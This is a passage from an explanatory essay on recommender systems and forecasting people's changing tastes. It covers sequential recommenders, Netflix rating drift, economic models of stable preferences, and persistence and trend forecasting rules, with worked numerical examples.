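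Successors followed quickly. Khrylchenko and colleagues built ARGUS for Yandex's music service and trained versions with up to a billion parameters, though the one they tested live had 126 million. Xu, Hsiao and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders*, describe a billion-parameter model at Netflix that they retrain repeatedly on two trillion recorded behaviours. At Kuaishou, *GEMs* (2026) reports gains on all key measures over a generative model limited to the latest 256 interactions. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) covers Kwai, the company's app in Brazil, where generative retrieval supplies 57% of what people see. Successors in online retail include *LazFormer* (2026) and HERO, a system for the Chinese marketplace 1688 described in *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026). The table gives results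 from the companies' live tests on their own users.

| System | Compared with | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| HSTU, Meta | Meta's earlier ranking model | 12.4% on the main engagement measure |
| ARGUS, Yandex | The existing production system | 2.26% more listening time, 6.37% higher chance of a like |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec, Kwai | OneRec with one decoder | 0.37% more time per device |
| LazFormer, online shop | A smaller model of similar type | 3.38% more orders, 9.85% higher sales value |
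| HERO, 1688 | An earlier generative model | 3.4% higher sales value |

These results are good evidence that the models make people use a service more or buy more from it, but weak evidence about changing tastes. The tests of the last three systems lasted from one to about two weeks, which is too short for most people's tastes to change much, and better predicting what someone wants that evening would produce the same gains.

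ARGUS found that older interactions improved predictions even on a music service, where logs are long enough that a model might have done without them. Lengthening the history from 512 to 2,048 interactions raised its contribution to ranking accuracy from 1.01% to 2.32%, and extending it to 8,192 raised the contribution to 2.77%. The increase from 2,048 to 8,192 helped about as much as enlarging the network from 126 million parameters to a billion.

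### Order, gaps and dates

GRU4Rec, SASRec and BERT4Rec in their basic forms use only the order of choices. If Ruth played a folk album, left the service for two years and came back to play jazz, these models would treat her history as if she had played both in one evening. Quadrana and colleagues defend this approach because two listeners may go through the same development at different speeds, and a model tied to dates would treat them differently. They add that the logged time may differ from the time when someone actually heard or watched the item. ARGUS, a large model, also numbers the positions in a history without measuring the time between them.

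Other models also use the time between choices. In *Large-Scale User Modeling with Recurrent Neural Networks for Music Discovery*, De Boom, Agrawal and colleagues (2017) added two inputs to a network for Spotify listeners, the number of seconds since the previous song and where the person had started the song, such as a playlist or a search. These inputs made no significant difference. HSTU adds a learned amount to each attention score, depending on how far apart two events are in position and in time. When Zhai and colleagues removed this amount, the ranking error on the main engagement measure rose by 0.0043, and they consider a difference of 0.001 significant. The test removed position and time together, so it doesn't show how much of the increase was due to time.

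*PinnerFormer* (Pancha, Leskovec and colleagues, 2022) describes a model built for the image-sharing site Pinterest that uses the dates of a person's actions as well as their order. For each action, the model receives the date, the time since the previous action, and the time between it and the person's latest action. These are encoded as waves of several fixed lengths, so the model can represent a season as well as a single day. Recall was measured as the share of images someone went on to save or look at closely that the model ranked in its top ten against a million random ones. Removing the time information lowered recall from 0.229 to 0.210, while keeping it but removing the numbers that mark each action's position lowered recall only to 0.228.

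### What the training loss rewards

Many next-item models learn by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which for a single choice is

$$L = -\ln p(i_{t+1} \mid i_1, \dots, i_t)$$

A model's loss is 0.69 if it gave the chosen item a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if it gave the item a probability of 0.01. The formula does not include the reason for the choice.

Suppose Ruth plays 1,000 tracks in the autumn. For 980 of them she is continuing an album, running her work playlist or returning to a favourite, and the other 20 are her first choral pieces. Raising the probability of each routine play from 0.5 to 0.6 cuts the total loss by 179. Raising the probability of each choral piece tenfold, from 0.001 to 0.01, cuts it by 46. The modest improvement on routine plays therefore reduces the loss nearly four times as much as the tenfold improvement on the plays that mark a change in her taste.

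People tend to play similar songs in a row. De Boom and colleagues found that a typical stretch of 150 songs contained only seven jumps to a clearly different kind of song, with an hour or more of similar music between jumps. When they trained their network to predict only the next song, it relied too heavily on the most recent one, so after 100 classical songs and one pop song, it would predict pop. They also removed a listener's recently played songs and artists from the test answers, because repeats were too easy to predict.

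Choices driven by popularity and timing are even easier to predict. Xu and colleagues sorted Netflix's prediction tasks into three groups and estimated the limit that accuracy would approach on each as models grew. They measured accuracy by averaging one divided by the rank the model gave the correct title, so a perfect model scores 1. The estimated limit was about 1 for choices driven by launches, availability and general demand, 0.60 for what people watch in the short term, and 0.31 for long-term personal taste. On these estimates, a much larger model could become nearly perfect at predicting that people will watch new releases and still be quite poor at predicting individual taste.

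They also measured how quickly predictions lose accuracy as they age. When outputs were 48 hours old, accuracy fell by 41% for short-term viewing but by at most 4% for long-term taste, so a persistence forecast of taste loses very little over two days. Most of the benefit of fresh data seems to come from knowing what someone is in the middle of watching.

A model can also do well by imitating the recommender that produced the log. Much of what Ruth plays next is something the service has just shown her, and Khrylchenko and colleagues point out that a next-item model trained on such data partly learns to reproduce the old system's suggestions. They give ARGUS information on whether each item came from a recommendation, and they add a second loss for predicting whether the person skipped the track, liked it or heard it out. This separates being shown a song from liking it. SASRec doesn't make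 this distinction because it is trained only on positive interactions. They didn't test the full system with and without the second loss, so its share of the gains is unknown.

The problem grows when a model's own suggestions enter its training data. *TGR* (2026) describes a system that Tencent launched on its media platform and then trained on people's responses to its recommendations. The developers credit this training with part of the system's long-term gain, which was larger than the gain in the initial two-week test. The training may well have improved the recommendations, but it also makes the record of people's choices depend increasingly on what the model has offered them.

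### Shuffling the histories

If these models learned how tastes develop, shuffling people's histories should make their predictions much worse. Klenitskiy, Volodkevich and colleagues (2024) tested this on 15 datasets in *Does It Look Sequential?*. They trained SASRec and GRU4Rec on histories in the right order, then shuffled the test histories, leaving each person's final item in place, and measured how far the hit rate for that item fell. Nine of the results show the range.

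| Dataset | SASRec | GRU4Rec |
|---|---|---|
| Yelp, business reviews | −2% | −7% |
| RetailRocket, online shop | −4% | −7% |
| Foursquare, places visited | −7% | 0% |
| Gowalla, places visited | −8% | −5% |
| Steam, video games | −10% | −8% |
| Beauty, Amazon products | −39% | −25% |
| MovieLens 20M, film ratings | −59% | −63% |
| Zvuk, music | −68% | −79% |
| 30Music, music | −90% | −95% |

Klenitskiy and colleagues concluded that the first five datasets have weak sequential structure. On these, the models rely mostly on which items a person has chosen, as matrix factorisation does. Yelp still appeared in 19% of the 130 conference papers on sequential recommendation that they surveyed. Some of the reported progress in modelling sequences therefore comes from data where order hardly matters.

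The music results show that order can matter a great deal, but shuffling removes both the order in which tastes change over months and the order of tracks on an album. In the 30Music data, shuffling reduced the number of pairs in which one item regularly came straight after another from about 274,000 to fewer than 500. Someone who plays albums from start to finish produces thousands of such pairs without any change of taste. Shuffling the tracks within each session while keeping the sessions in order would have separated the two effects.

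There are also reasons to be cautious about the size of the drops. The models were not trained on shuffled histories, so part of the damage may come from unfamiliar input, and a model retrained on shuffled data might recover some of the loss. The drops also depend on which users are included. For a dataset of video game reviews, a looser filter shrank the drop on a related accuracy measure from 38% to 6%.

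### Training on choices further ahead

One way to keep a model from focusing too narrowly on the immediate next choice is to change what it is trained to predict. Pancha and colleagues wanted PinnerFormer to predict everything a person would engage with over the next two weeks. In training, they picked random points in each person's history and had the model predict, from each point, one positive action chosen at random from the following 28 days, so that later actions were as likely to be the target as immediate ones.

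They then computed a single representation of each person and tested it on the next 14 days. Training on the next action alone gave a recall of 0.186, and SASRec's method of predicting the next action at every step gave 0.198. The 28-day objective reached 0.229, 16% better than SASRec's. It also scored higher, 0.264 against 0.251, when the researchers updated the representation after every action and tested it on the action that followed. This surprised them, since SASRec's objective trains for predicting the next action. A single next action is apparently such a noisy sign of what someone likes that training on a wider sample of actions improves even next-action predictions.

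Pancha and colleagues think the model learned more stable interests. If so, the objective improved the estimate of present taste, and so improved the forecast that assumes this taste will persist. The objective could also have taught the model how tastes change. If people who save pictures of engagement rings tend to be saving wedding dresses three weeks later, a 28-day target rewards the model for learning that pattern, while a next-action target hardly does. An average over all users can't show how much of the gain came from such cases.

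In a live test, replacing Pinterest's older user representation with PinnerFormer raised time spent by 1% and saves from the home feed by 7.5%. The older system differed in many other ways, so these figures don't isolate the effect of predicting further ahead. *TransAct V2* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a later ranking system for the same feed that still includes a loss for predicting a person's next action, which it combines with very long histories.

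De Boom and colleagues trained one network to predict a song between one and ten plays ahead, and another to predict one between 25 and 50 plays ahead. For the next ten songs, 2.03% of the short-range network's suggestions were right, compared with 1.40% of the long-range network's. For songs 30 to 50 plays ahead, the long-range network did slightly better, with 1.63% right compared with 1.53%.

The more interesting comparison is with a weighted average of the songs a person has just played, which amounts to a persistence forecast. The best such average scored 1.06% on the later songs, and the long-range network scored about 50% higher. Repeats can't explain the difference, because the test left out every artist in the listener's previous 100 songs. The network may have learned what listeners tend to move on to, or it may just summarise their current tastes better. The forecast horizon is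 short, at fifty songs or about three hours of music, though gaps between sessions and the removal of repeats would spread those songs over a longer period.

Xu and colleagues at Netflix had a more practical reason to look ahead. Their service often uses stored predictions, and a person may have already watched the predicted title by the time it is shown. They therefore trained the model on several upcoming titles at once, giving less weight to later ones. With predictions up to 48 hours old, this improved accuracy by 22% for long-term taste and by 28% for the other two groups of tasks. With fresh predictions, it still improved accuracy by about 20% for long-term taste but reduced it for the other two groups, because the immediate next title was a better target for them. Even this training mostly covers the next few hours, because the weights halve every hour. A title watched a day later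 counts for less than a ten-millionth as much as one watched immediately.

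## Telling a change of taste from other changes in the record

timeSVD++ and next-item models both fit changes in a choice record without identifying their causes. Suppose that Ruth's piano jazz increased between January and July because of a free trial of a jazz channel that ends in August. Its share will probably fall back, so a persistence forecast for October will be too high, and a trend extrapolation will be even further off.

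### Eight causes and how to check for them

Each of the causes below can change a record while the person's taste stays the same.

| Cause | Check | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed rating scale | Do the person's ratings of all kinds of items shift together? | Many ratings before and after, and the dates of changes to the rating screen |
| Mood | Has the shift gone by the next day? | Several ratings a day on many days |
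| Several people on one account | Do two patterns alternate, instead of one replacing the other? | Time and device for each choice, or separate profiles |
| Season | Does the same change come back every year? | At least two full years per person |
| New supply | Does the change also appear in choices among items that were available throughout? | A dated catalogue, and a log of what the service showed |
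| Price | Do choices change back when the price does? | Prices of the items bought and passed over, and the person's budget |
| Population-wide fashion | Did most people's choices move the same way at the same time? | Dated choices of many other people |
| Habit | Does a choice that an outside event forced on someone make them repeat it? | An interruption unrelated to taste, such as a shop running out |

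Some of these checks are weaker than they look. The one-day terms in timeSVD++, for example, remove the effects of mood and of a housemate's ratings without separating the two. A fashion may change what people really like as well as what they pick, and the check can only show that the cause wasn't peculiar to one person. (A stricter version subtracts the reactions of similar people to the same item.)

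The check for a changed scale requires a record of when the rating screen changed. *MovieLens datasets context and history*, from GroupLens, the lab that runs MovieLens, includes a graph of the average rating in each month over 17 years, with lines marking when members could first give half-stars and when clickable stars replaced a dropdown menu. The ratings stayed surprisingly consistent throughout. Netflix's ratings did not stay consistent, and outside researchers didn't have the dates of changes to its rating screen.

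### The 2004 jump in Netflix ratings

In early 2004, about 1,500 days into the Netflix data, the average rating rose suddenly from around 3.4 stars to above 3.6. Koren considered three explanations.

1. People were watching films that suited them better. Netflix may have improved its recommendations, which drove 60% of its rentals, or made it easier to notice appealing films on its website.
2. People were giving more stars to films in general. Netflix might, for instance, have changed the labels, since five stars are easier to give if they mean "loved it" than if they mean "superb movie". This was a guess, and Koren had no record of such a change.
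3. The customers were different. Most of them gave their first rating in 2004 or later, and newcomers might have less refined tastes than early adopters.

He could reject the third explanation without a model, because people who had been rating films since before 2003 also began giving higher ratings in early 2004.

To choose between the other two explanations, he fitted timeSVD++ with 50 factors and split its predictions into a baseline (the average rating plus the two biases) and an interaction (the match between film and person). The interaction should rise if people were finding films that suited them better, and the baseline should rise if they had become more generous with stars.

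The interaction began rising steadily in early 2004 and kept rising to the end of the data. The baseline jumped once at about the same time, by less than the interaction's total rise. Koren concluded that Netflix had kept getting better at matching people with films, and that something else had shifted the whole rating scale in early 2004. Identifying the cause of that shift would take more information about the circumstances.

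On this account, the average rose by about a fifth of a star without anyone's taste changing, but the split doesn't quite establish that. If people had come to enjoy films more, the model would have put the increase in the baseline, where it looks the same as a change in what the stars mean. The interaction is ambiguous too, because the match improves both when people find films closer to their tastes and when their tastes move towards the films they are watching. Fixing each person's factors at their 2003 values and recomputing the match for later films would help to separate these two explanations.

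Koren used the same split to explain why films received higher ratings the longer they had been in the data, a pattern that could be mistaken for a growing taste for classics. The interaction rose steadily with a film's age, while the baseline rose only between 1,000 and 1,500 days, possibly as a side effect of the 2004 jump. When he kept only the 44 million or so ratings of films that had been in the data for at least 1,500 days, the baseline stopped rising but the interaction kept rising. He inferred that old films aren't better, but that people choose them more carefully than new films, which they will try even if the films don't really suit them.

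### The same guests a year later

Airbnb guests can narrow a search with filters such as a pool, a crib or a minimum number of bedrooms. Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SIFT*, compared the filters each guest used in two non-overlapping twelve-month periods to find out how much individual guests change. Both periods covered the same seasons, so summer holidays could not be mistaken for a change of taste.

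The most-used filter differed between the two years for 60–65% of guests. On average, 2.65 of a guest's top five filters (53%) were the same in both years, and 44% of guests had two or fewer in common. The results held when the researchers excluded automated traffic, and when they kept only filters whose overall use was stable. The second check makes it less likely that a fashion or a newly added filter was the main cause.

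Some individual cases are easy to interpret. Several guests asked for more bedrooms or beds in the second year, as a growing family or group of friends would. Others never used the crib filter in the first year but used it more than any other in the second. Their filters from the first year have become a poor guide to their next booking, whether or not having a baby counts as a change of taste.

Chance probably accounts for a good deal of the headline figure, though. Suppose a guest makes three filtered searches a year, each with a 0.6 probability of asking for a pool and a 0.4 probability of asking for a kitchen. The pool will be the top filter in 65% of years, so two years will have different top filters 46% of the time, even though the guest's tastes never change. Comparing alternate searches within a single year would show how much disagreement to expect when hardly any time has passed.

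Dabriwal and colleagues also measured how often searches with a given filter ended in a booking. That rate changed by an average of 24.2% between the two years, weighted by how much guests used each filter. They concluded that guests' preferences change far more rapidly than a filter's value for bookings. The comparison is not quite fair, because the booking rates are averages over the whole population, which tend to be steadier than any one person's behaviour.

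### How predictably a population drifts

To judge whether a change is peculiar to one person, a service needs to know how much everyone else is changing. Weile and Sekara (2025), in *Predictable Drifts in Collective Cultural Attention*, measured this for Danish public libraries, using 136 million loans to almost three million people from 2020 to 2024. They worked out each title's share of all loans in a month, then compared months with the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

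$$\mathrm{JSD}(P,Q) = \frac12 \sum_i \left( p_i \log_2 \frac{2p_i}{p_i+q_i} + q_i \log_2 \frac{2q_i}{p_i+q_i} \right)$$

Here $p_i$ and $q_i$ are title $i$'s shares in the two months. The result is 0 if each title has the same share in both months and 1 if the months have no titles in common. If two books split the loans 50–50 in one month and 70–30 in the next, the result is 0.03.

The divergence between consecutive months was nearly constant, apart from small peaks each winter that came mostly from children's Christmas books. The divergence from a fixed starting month kept growing. This regularity makes the amount of drift easy to predict. Weile and Sekara assumed that loans would drift as much between two months as they had between the same two months a year earlier, and their average error was below 10% for every group of borrowers.

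The researchers could not predict which books would gain or lose readers. The 100 titles that contributed most to a month's change accounted for only about 10% of it, and just 14% of them were in the top 100 again the following month. A forecaster can therefore predict quite accurately how much borrowing will change by next spring without being able to predict what people will borrow.

Over the long run, women's loans drifted further from their starting point than men's, and those of people over 65 drifted further than those of people aged 30 to 45. Part of the age gap arose because the younger group borrows many children's books, which drift slowly. Without children's books, the age gap shrank, the gap between men and women widened, and drift was also clearly higher among people with at least a bachelor's degree and among residents of large cities.

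Weile and Sekara checked whether a shortage of copies explained the pattern. Digital books have no waiting list, and their drift was nearly identical to that of physical books. But this check doesn't rule out the arrival of new titles as a cause. A reader who borrows every new Danish crime novel adds to the drift each month while her taste stays the same. The figures are a better guide to how often a library should retrain its recommender than to how quickly its readers' tastes are changing.

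### Changed tastes or changed prices

Some economists doubt that changing tastes explain much of the change in people's behaviour. In *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, Stigler and Becker (1977) proposed treating tastes as stable over time and similar between people. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in incomes, prices or what people give up besides money.

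They argue that people use goods, time and skill to produce the things they ultimately want. One of their examples is music appreciation, $M$:

$$M_t = M(\text{time}_t,\, S_t), \qquad S_t = h(M_{t-1}, M_{t-2}, \dots, E)$$

$S$ is a person's "consumption capital" for music, the skill built up through past appreciation and education ($E$). As $S$ grows, each hour of listening yields more appreciation, so the implicit cost of a unit of appreciation (its shadow price) falls.

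Suppose Ruth listened to jazz for an hour a day in January and got one unit of appreciation from each hour. By July an hour gives her two units, so a unit takes her 30 minutes instead of 60. If she now wants three units a day, she will listen for 90 minutes. If she wants one and a half, she will listen for 45. Her logged listening could therefore rise or fall, and on Stigler and Becker's account her underlying taste would be the same in both cases.

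Stigler and Becker explain heroin addiction with the same model they use for music appreciation, but with the effect of past consumption reversed. Past use lowers the euphoria a person gets from a dose, so someone whose demand for euphoria hardly responds to its cost will take more heroin and enjoy it less. In their view, advertising persuades people, rightly or wrongly, that a product will give them more of something they already wanted. They also argue that followers of fashion have a constant desire for social distinction, but the clothes that confer it keep changing.

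Stigler and Becker admit that nobody can prove their thesis directly. They defend it as more useful than the alternative, because "tastes changed" can explain anything and tends to end the inquiry. Their thesis suggests other things a forecaster should look at, such as the value of a person's time. If Ruth takes a better-paid job, she gives up more potential earnings for each hour she spends listening, so she may listen less, even though a forecaster could not have predicted this from her log.

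Revealed-preference tests check whether any stable taste could have produced a person's purchases at the recorded prices. Suppose jazz and folk concerts both cost £10 in spring, and Ruth buys one jazz ticket and three folk tickets for £40. In autumn jazz costs £20 and folk still costs £10, and she buys three jazz tickets and one folk ticket for £70. In spring she could have bought the autumn selection for the same £40, and in autumn she could have bought the spring selection for £50, £20 less than she spent. Each time she turned down the selection she bought in the other season, so no stable taste for the two kinds of concert fits both choices.

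Adams, Blundell and colleagues (2015), in *Prices versus preferences*, developed a way to calculate the smallest change of taste that would fit such purchases. They write a person's utility as

$$u_t(q) = v(q) + \alpha_t q_1$$

where $v$ is a stable taste for all goods, $q_1$ is the amount of one particular good and $\alpha_t$ is the shift in taste for it at time $t$. Someone with this utility buys the same things as someone whose taste is just $v$ and who faces a "virtual price" of $p_1 - \alpha_t/\lambda_t$ for the good. Here $p_1$ is the actual price, and $\lambda_t$, the value of an extra pound to the person, converts the shift into money. Ruth's autumn purchases make sense if a jazz ticket felt like £10 or less to her instead of £20. The smallest change of taste that fits is therefore worth £10 a ticket.

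Adams and colleagues applied the method to British smokers aged 25 to 35 in 1980, using household spending surveys up to 2000. Tobacco became much more expensive relative to other goods in that period. They concluded that the price rise alone could not explain the fall in smoking in any of their groups. Tastes moved further from tobacco among more educated people, but education made no significant difference among heavy smokers.

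These estimates combine change over time with lasting differences between groups, because the method measures all groups against the 1980 tastes of less educated heavy smokers. For that reference group, the estimated shift was not significantly different from zero in several periods. Each survey also covered different households, so the researchers had to assume that people kept the same rank within their education group by how much they smoked.

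Adams and colleagues also proved that if the amount bought of one good is never exactly the same twice, a changing taste for that good alone can explain any finite series of purchases. A record of this kind therefore can't rule out a change of taste. Nor can it rule out stable tastes, because the virtual-price formula makes every change of taste equivalent to a change in some hidden cost. Stigler and Becker could say, for example, that smokers always cared about their health and had learned what cigarettes were doing to it. The tests can reject only the narrower claim that tastes were stable and the recorded prices were the only ones that mattered.

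### Habit or a lasting difference

People who played jazz yesterday are more likely than others to play it today. This may be because playing jazz makes people play more of it, or because some people like jazz more than others do. Heckman (1981), in *Heterogeneity and State Dependence*, calls the first "true state dependence" and the second "spurious state dependence". He illustrates them with people drawing coloured balls from urns, and a version of his example shows how hard they are to tell apart.

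In a simple model of habit, each of 600 listeners has an urn with one red ball and one black ball. Every evening they draw a ball, play jazz if it is red and folk if it is black, then put it back with another ball of the same colour. Everybody starts out the same, and each choice makes a repeat more likely.

Now take 600 other listeners who have no habits. Each has a fixed probability of playing jazz on any evening, and these probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. After two evenings, the expected numbers are as follows.

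| First evening, second evening | Habit | Fixed differences |
|---|---|---|
| Jazz, jazz | 200 | 200 |
| Jazz, folk | 100 | 100 |
| Folk, jazz | 100 | 100 |
| Folk, folk | 200 | 200 |

In both groups, two thirds of those who played jazz on the first evening play it again on the second. The expected numbers in the two groups still match after three evenings and after a thousand.

Heckman proposed using long individual histories to separate habit from fixed differences between people, by checking whether a person's probability of doing something changes with experience. This works for many kinds of habit. If only the red balls multiplied, for example, one sixth of listeners would play jazz and then folk, while a quarter would play folk and then jazz, whereas fixed differences would make the two orders equally common. In studying married women's employment, he found that past work made later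 work more likely for those past their childbearing years, but that failing to control properly for differences between women greatly exaggerated the effect.

Kong, Dubé and Daljord (2024) proved in *Nonparametric Estimation of Demand with Switching Costs* that, without further assumptions, shoppers' choices between brands are always compatible with no habit at all. Adding assumptions from standard economic models narrowed the range of possible answers, but it remained wide. Across the types of packaged goods they studied, habit then accounted for at least 10.8% and at most 72.2% of purchases.

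An analyst can't tell from choices alone whether one jazz evening makes the next more likely, unless they assume something about how habits work. Choices alone also don't show whether Ruth has come to like jazz more or has just become better at listening to it. A longer log of the same kind may not help with either question.

An outside event that changes what people choose, for reasons unrelated to their tastes, can help show whether habit affects their later choices. *Identifying State Dependence in Brand Choice* (Levine and Seiler, 2022) uses hurricanes. When a storm is approaching, Americans stock up on bottled water, shops apparently run out of the popular brands, and people take whatever is left. If habit matters, some of them should keep buying the new brand afterwards.

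Levine and Seiler followed about 15,000 households through 14 hurricanes and compared them with other households. They had no record of empty shelves, so they inferred shortages from surges in sales and brand switching. Purchases of people's earlier brands dropped around the time of the storm and returned to their previous course immediately afterwards. The researchers found no sign of habit, and their estimate was precise. But they did find habit in bottled water purchases when they used the usual method, which relies on people switching brands because of discounts. They suspect that discounts tend to coincide with advertising or better shelf placement, which may continue after the discount ends and keep people buying the brand.

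Most of these households bought an unfamiliar brand only once. Someone who drank a different brand of water, or listened to choral music, for three months might well come to like it.

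## Projecting taste forward: persistence, averages, trends and learned paths

Once a service has separated changes of taste from the other changes in a person's record, it still has to predict what the person will like next. The simplest rules repeat, average or extend only the person's own past tastes, so they can't predict a change that the person hasn't begun. A rule learned from other people's histories can, if others have made the same change before.

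### Four rules for the next session

Suppose that Ruth's music service scores her liking for jazz after each of ten listening sessions. Her true liking rises by $g$ points per session, and each score is her true liking plus independent random noise with a variance of 1:

$$x_t = a + g\,t + \varepsilon_t$$

The service is forecasting her true liking at session 11. A forecast's expected squared error is the square of its bias (its average error) plus the variance that noise causes in the forecast. *LATTE* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives general formulas for the first two rules in the table and points out that a fitted line has no bias in this setting.

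| Rule | Forecast for session 11 | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | Mean of all ten scores | $30.25g^2 + 0.1$ |
| Last score | $x_{10}$ | $g^2 + 1$ |
| Two-point trend | $x_{10} + (x_{10} - x_9)$ | 5 |
| Fitted line | Least-squares line through all ten scores, extended to session 11 | 0.467 |

The average describes Ruth's liking at the midpoint of the record, session 5.5, so it lags by 5.5 sessions of drift. In return, it reduces the noise variance to a tenth. The last score lags by only one session but keeps all of its noise. The two-point trend has no lag, but it doubles the last score and subtracts the one before, which gives a variance of 4 + 1 = 5. The fitted line also has no lag, and its variance is

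$$\frac{1}{10} + \frac{(11-5.5)^2}{82.5} = 0.467$$

where 82.5 is the sum of the squared distances of the ten sessions from their midpoint.

The line beats the average only when $g$ is greater than about 0.11. If Ruth's taste is drifting more slowly than that, the service should use the average, which ignores the order of her sessions, even though the drift is real. The last score beats the average only when the drift is above about 0.18 per session. With 40 sessions instead of ten, the line would beat the average at any drift above about 0.014, as long as the drift stayed steady for all 40.

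### Two futures with the same past

Now suppose $g$ is 0.2 and the service forecasts session 20, still from only the first ten scores. Ruth's liking may keep rising at the same rate, or it may have stopped rising at session 10.

| Rule | Squared error if the rise continues | Squared error if it stopped |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 8.51 | 0.91 |
| Last score | 5 | 1 |
| Fitted line | 2.65 | 6.65 |
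| Fitted line, with half the further rise | 2.19 | 2.19 |

The record up to session 10 is the same in both cases, so the service can't tell from Ruth's scores alone which rule to use. It needs other information, such as how often rises like this one continue. If these are the only two possibilities, the line is a better choice than the last score only when the rise has at least a 71% chance of continuing.

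The last row is a compromise. Gardner and McKenzie wrote in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series* (1985) that most methods assume a trend will continue unabated, and that damping or ignoring trends that are unlikely to last can make forecasts more accurate. Damping means adding less at each step. If each step is 87% of the one before, ten steps add up to about half the full rise. In Ruth's case, the half-rise forecast is more accurate than the full line even if the rise continues, because the full line also extends the errors in its estimated slope. The flattening drift curve in timeSVD++ has a similar effect.

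A forecaster doesn't have to choose among these rules in advance. *Why the damped trend works* describes a single method that reduces to a simple average, a straight line or a random walk with damped drift, depending on its settings. The forecaster can use data to help choose the settings, but only if there are enough cases where the later values of the series are known.

### Why persistence is hard to beat

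A persistence forecast is the best possible one if taste follows a random walk, meaning that each change is random, averages zero and has nothing to do with earlier changes. Taste $h$ sessions from now is then

$$s_{t+h} = s_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{t+h}$$

The record gives no information about the later steps, and their average is zero, so the expected future value is the present value, $s_t$. Any other forecast has a larger expected squared error. *Some simple forecasting methods*, part of a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos, calls repeating the last value the naïve method and notes that it works remarkably well for many economic and financial series. The error still grows as the forecast looks further ahead. If each step has a variance of 0.1, the expected squared error is 0.1 after one session and 1 after ten.

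A random walk can easily look like a trend. Suppose a coin toss decides whether Ruth's liking for jazz goes up or down after each session. Over ten sessions her liking moves nine times, and there is an 18% chance that at least seven of those moves go the same way. Among a million such listeners, about 180,000 would seem to have tastes moving in a clear direction, and extending that trend would make the forecasts worse for all of them.

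When the scores are noisy, a weighted average of past scores estimates present taste better than the last score alone. If the steps in taste have a variance of 0.1 and the noise has a variance of 1, the best estimate from a long record gives the latest score 27% of the weight and spreads the rest over earlier ones. A forecast that uses this average is still a persistence forecast, because it predicts no change. A model can therefore beat the last score by a wide margin just by estimating present taste better.

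If changes in taste tend in one direction, a random walk with drift adds the average past change to the latest value for each step ahead. The forecast resembles a trend line that restarts from each new value (Nau, 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*).

Many interests seem to last, though no one has shown that tastes in general follow a random walk. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) analyses 1,554 sustained interests, drawn from a million records of people's online activity. In 77% of them the person kept returning to the same category, and in 13% the interest faded. A service that assumed every interest would continue would have been right about most of them. The sample covers only sustained interests, though, so it gives little information about passing ones or about how often people take up something new.

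### Forecasting how someone will write their next review

Li and colleagues compared several of these rules on real data. Their system, LATTE, helps a language model write a product review as a particular person would write it now. They tested it mainly on Amazon reviews of books, films and music.

LATTE first converts each of a person's past reviews into a list of 1,024 numbers. Much of that list describes the product, so LATTE subtracts a weighted average of the lists for up to 16 other people's earlier reviews of the same product:

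$$\tilde p_t = \mathrm{enc}(\text{own review}) - \sum_v w_v\, \mathrm{enc}(\text{review by } v)$$

People whose earlier reviews resemble this person's get more weight in the average. Suppose one of the numbers measures gloominess, and Ruth's review of a sad album scores 0.7 where similar listeners average 0.6. LATTE counts only the difference of 0.1 towards her state. Without the subtraction, a run of sad albums would look like a change in Ruth. LATTE then rescales the list of differences to a standard length, predicts the next list, and gives the prediction to the language model as a single artificial word.

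The researchers tried six predictors on the book reviews. Similarity is 1 when the forecast points in the same direction as the state computed from the person's actual next review. Text overlap measures how closely the wording of the generated review matches that of the real one.

| Predictor | How it forecasts | Similarity | Text overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last state | Repeats the latest state | 0.785 | 0.241 |
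| Linear trend | Adds the latest change to the latest state | 0.792 | 0.244 |
| Moving average | Blends the latest state with the average of all states | 0.831 | 0.252 |
| Attention | Blends past states using learned weights, then transforms the result | 0.876 | 0.258 |
| GRU | Updates a running summary after each state | 0.884 | 0.265 |
| Transformer | Uses two layers of attention | 0.886 | 0.262 |

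Extending the latest change improves similarity by only 0.007 over using the last state as the forecast, while averaging improves it by 0.046. The learned predictors do better still. Because they learn from many reviewers, they may have learned how reviewers' tastes tend to change, but these scores can't rule out that they only found better weights for estimating current tastes.

The levels are also puzzling. Elsewhere, Li and colleagues report an average similarity of 0.51 between a person's adjacent states. Using the last state as the forecast amounts to comparing adjacent states, so one would expect this average to be close to 0.785. The ranking of the predictors is probably more informative than the exact numbers.

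In the main test, which covered all three product categories, a plain average of the states gave a text overlap of 0.240. That was better than the last state (0.222) and the moving average (0.235), but worse than the GRU (0.259). In Ruth's example, the average wins when drift is slow compared with the noise.

LATTE predicts the style and content of a review one session ahead, which is some way from forecasting what a person will want next year. In Li and colleagues' example, a reader's reviews had already shifted from poetic to analytical several reviews earlier. LATTE followed that change and produced an analytical review, while a static profile produced a bland one.

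*MEMOIR* (Bae, 2026) tests the idea that tastes change in a steady direction, using a recommender for Amazon shoppers. The model summarises each month of a person's history, then combines their present state, their latest change and a predicted next state. A training penalty encourages successive changes to point the same way. Removing it made no practical difference to ranking accuracy, which went from 0.0643 to 0.0644. The latest change was still an input to the model, so this result doesn't show that direction is useless. Bae also warns that the assumption is wrong for people with seasonal tastes, whose changes regularly reverse.

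### A separate transition rule for each person

In the method of Lo and colleagues, the rule that moves person $i$'s latent factors from one period to the next is

$$P_i(t) = A_i\,P_i(t-1) + b_i$$

The matrix $A_i$ lets the present level of one factor affect the next level of another. For example, a taste for spectacle could lead to a taste for science fiction. The list $b_i$ adds a fixed amount to each factor in every period. If $A_i$ leaves the factors unchanged and $b_i$ is zero, the rule is a persistence forecast.

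On artificial data generated with a rule of this form, the method reduced RMSE by 7% to 27% compared with static matrix factorisation, and by roughly 20% in most of the ten settings. On real ratings, the reductions were 5.04% for the shopping site Ciao, 0.87% for Epinions, 0.78% for Flixster and 0.24% for MovieLens. Most of the gain on Ciao came from people whose factors moved in a consistent direction. On the other three sites, most people's factors moved in no consistent direction, and the forecasts were close to the static estimates.

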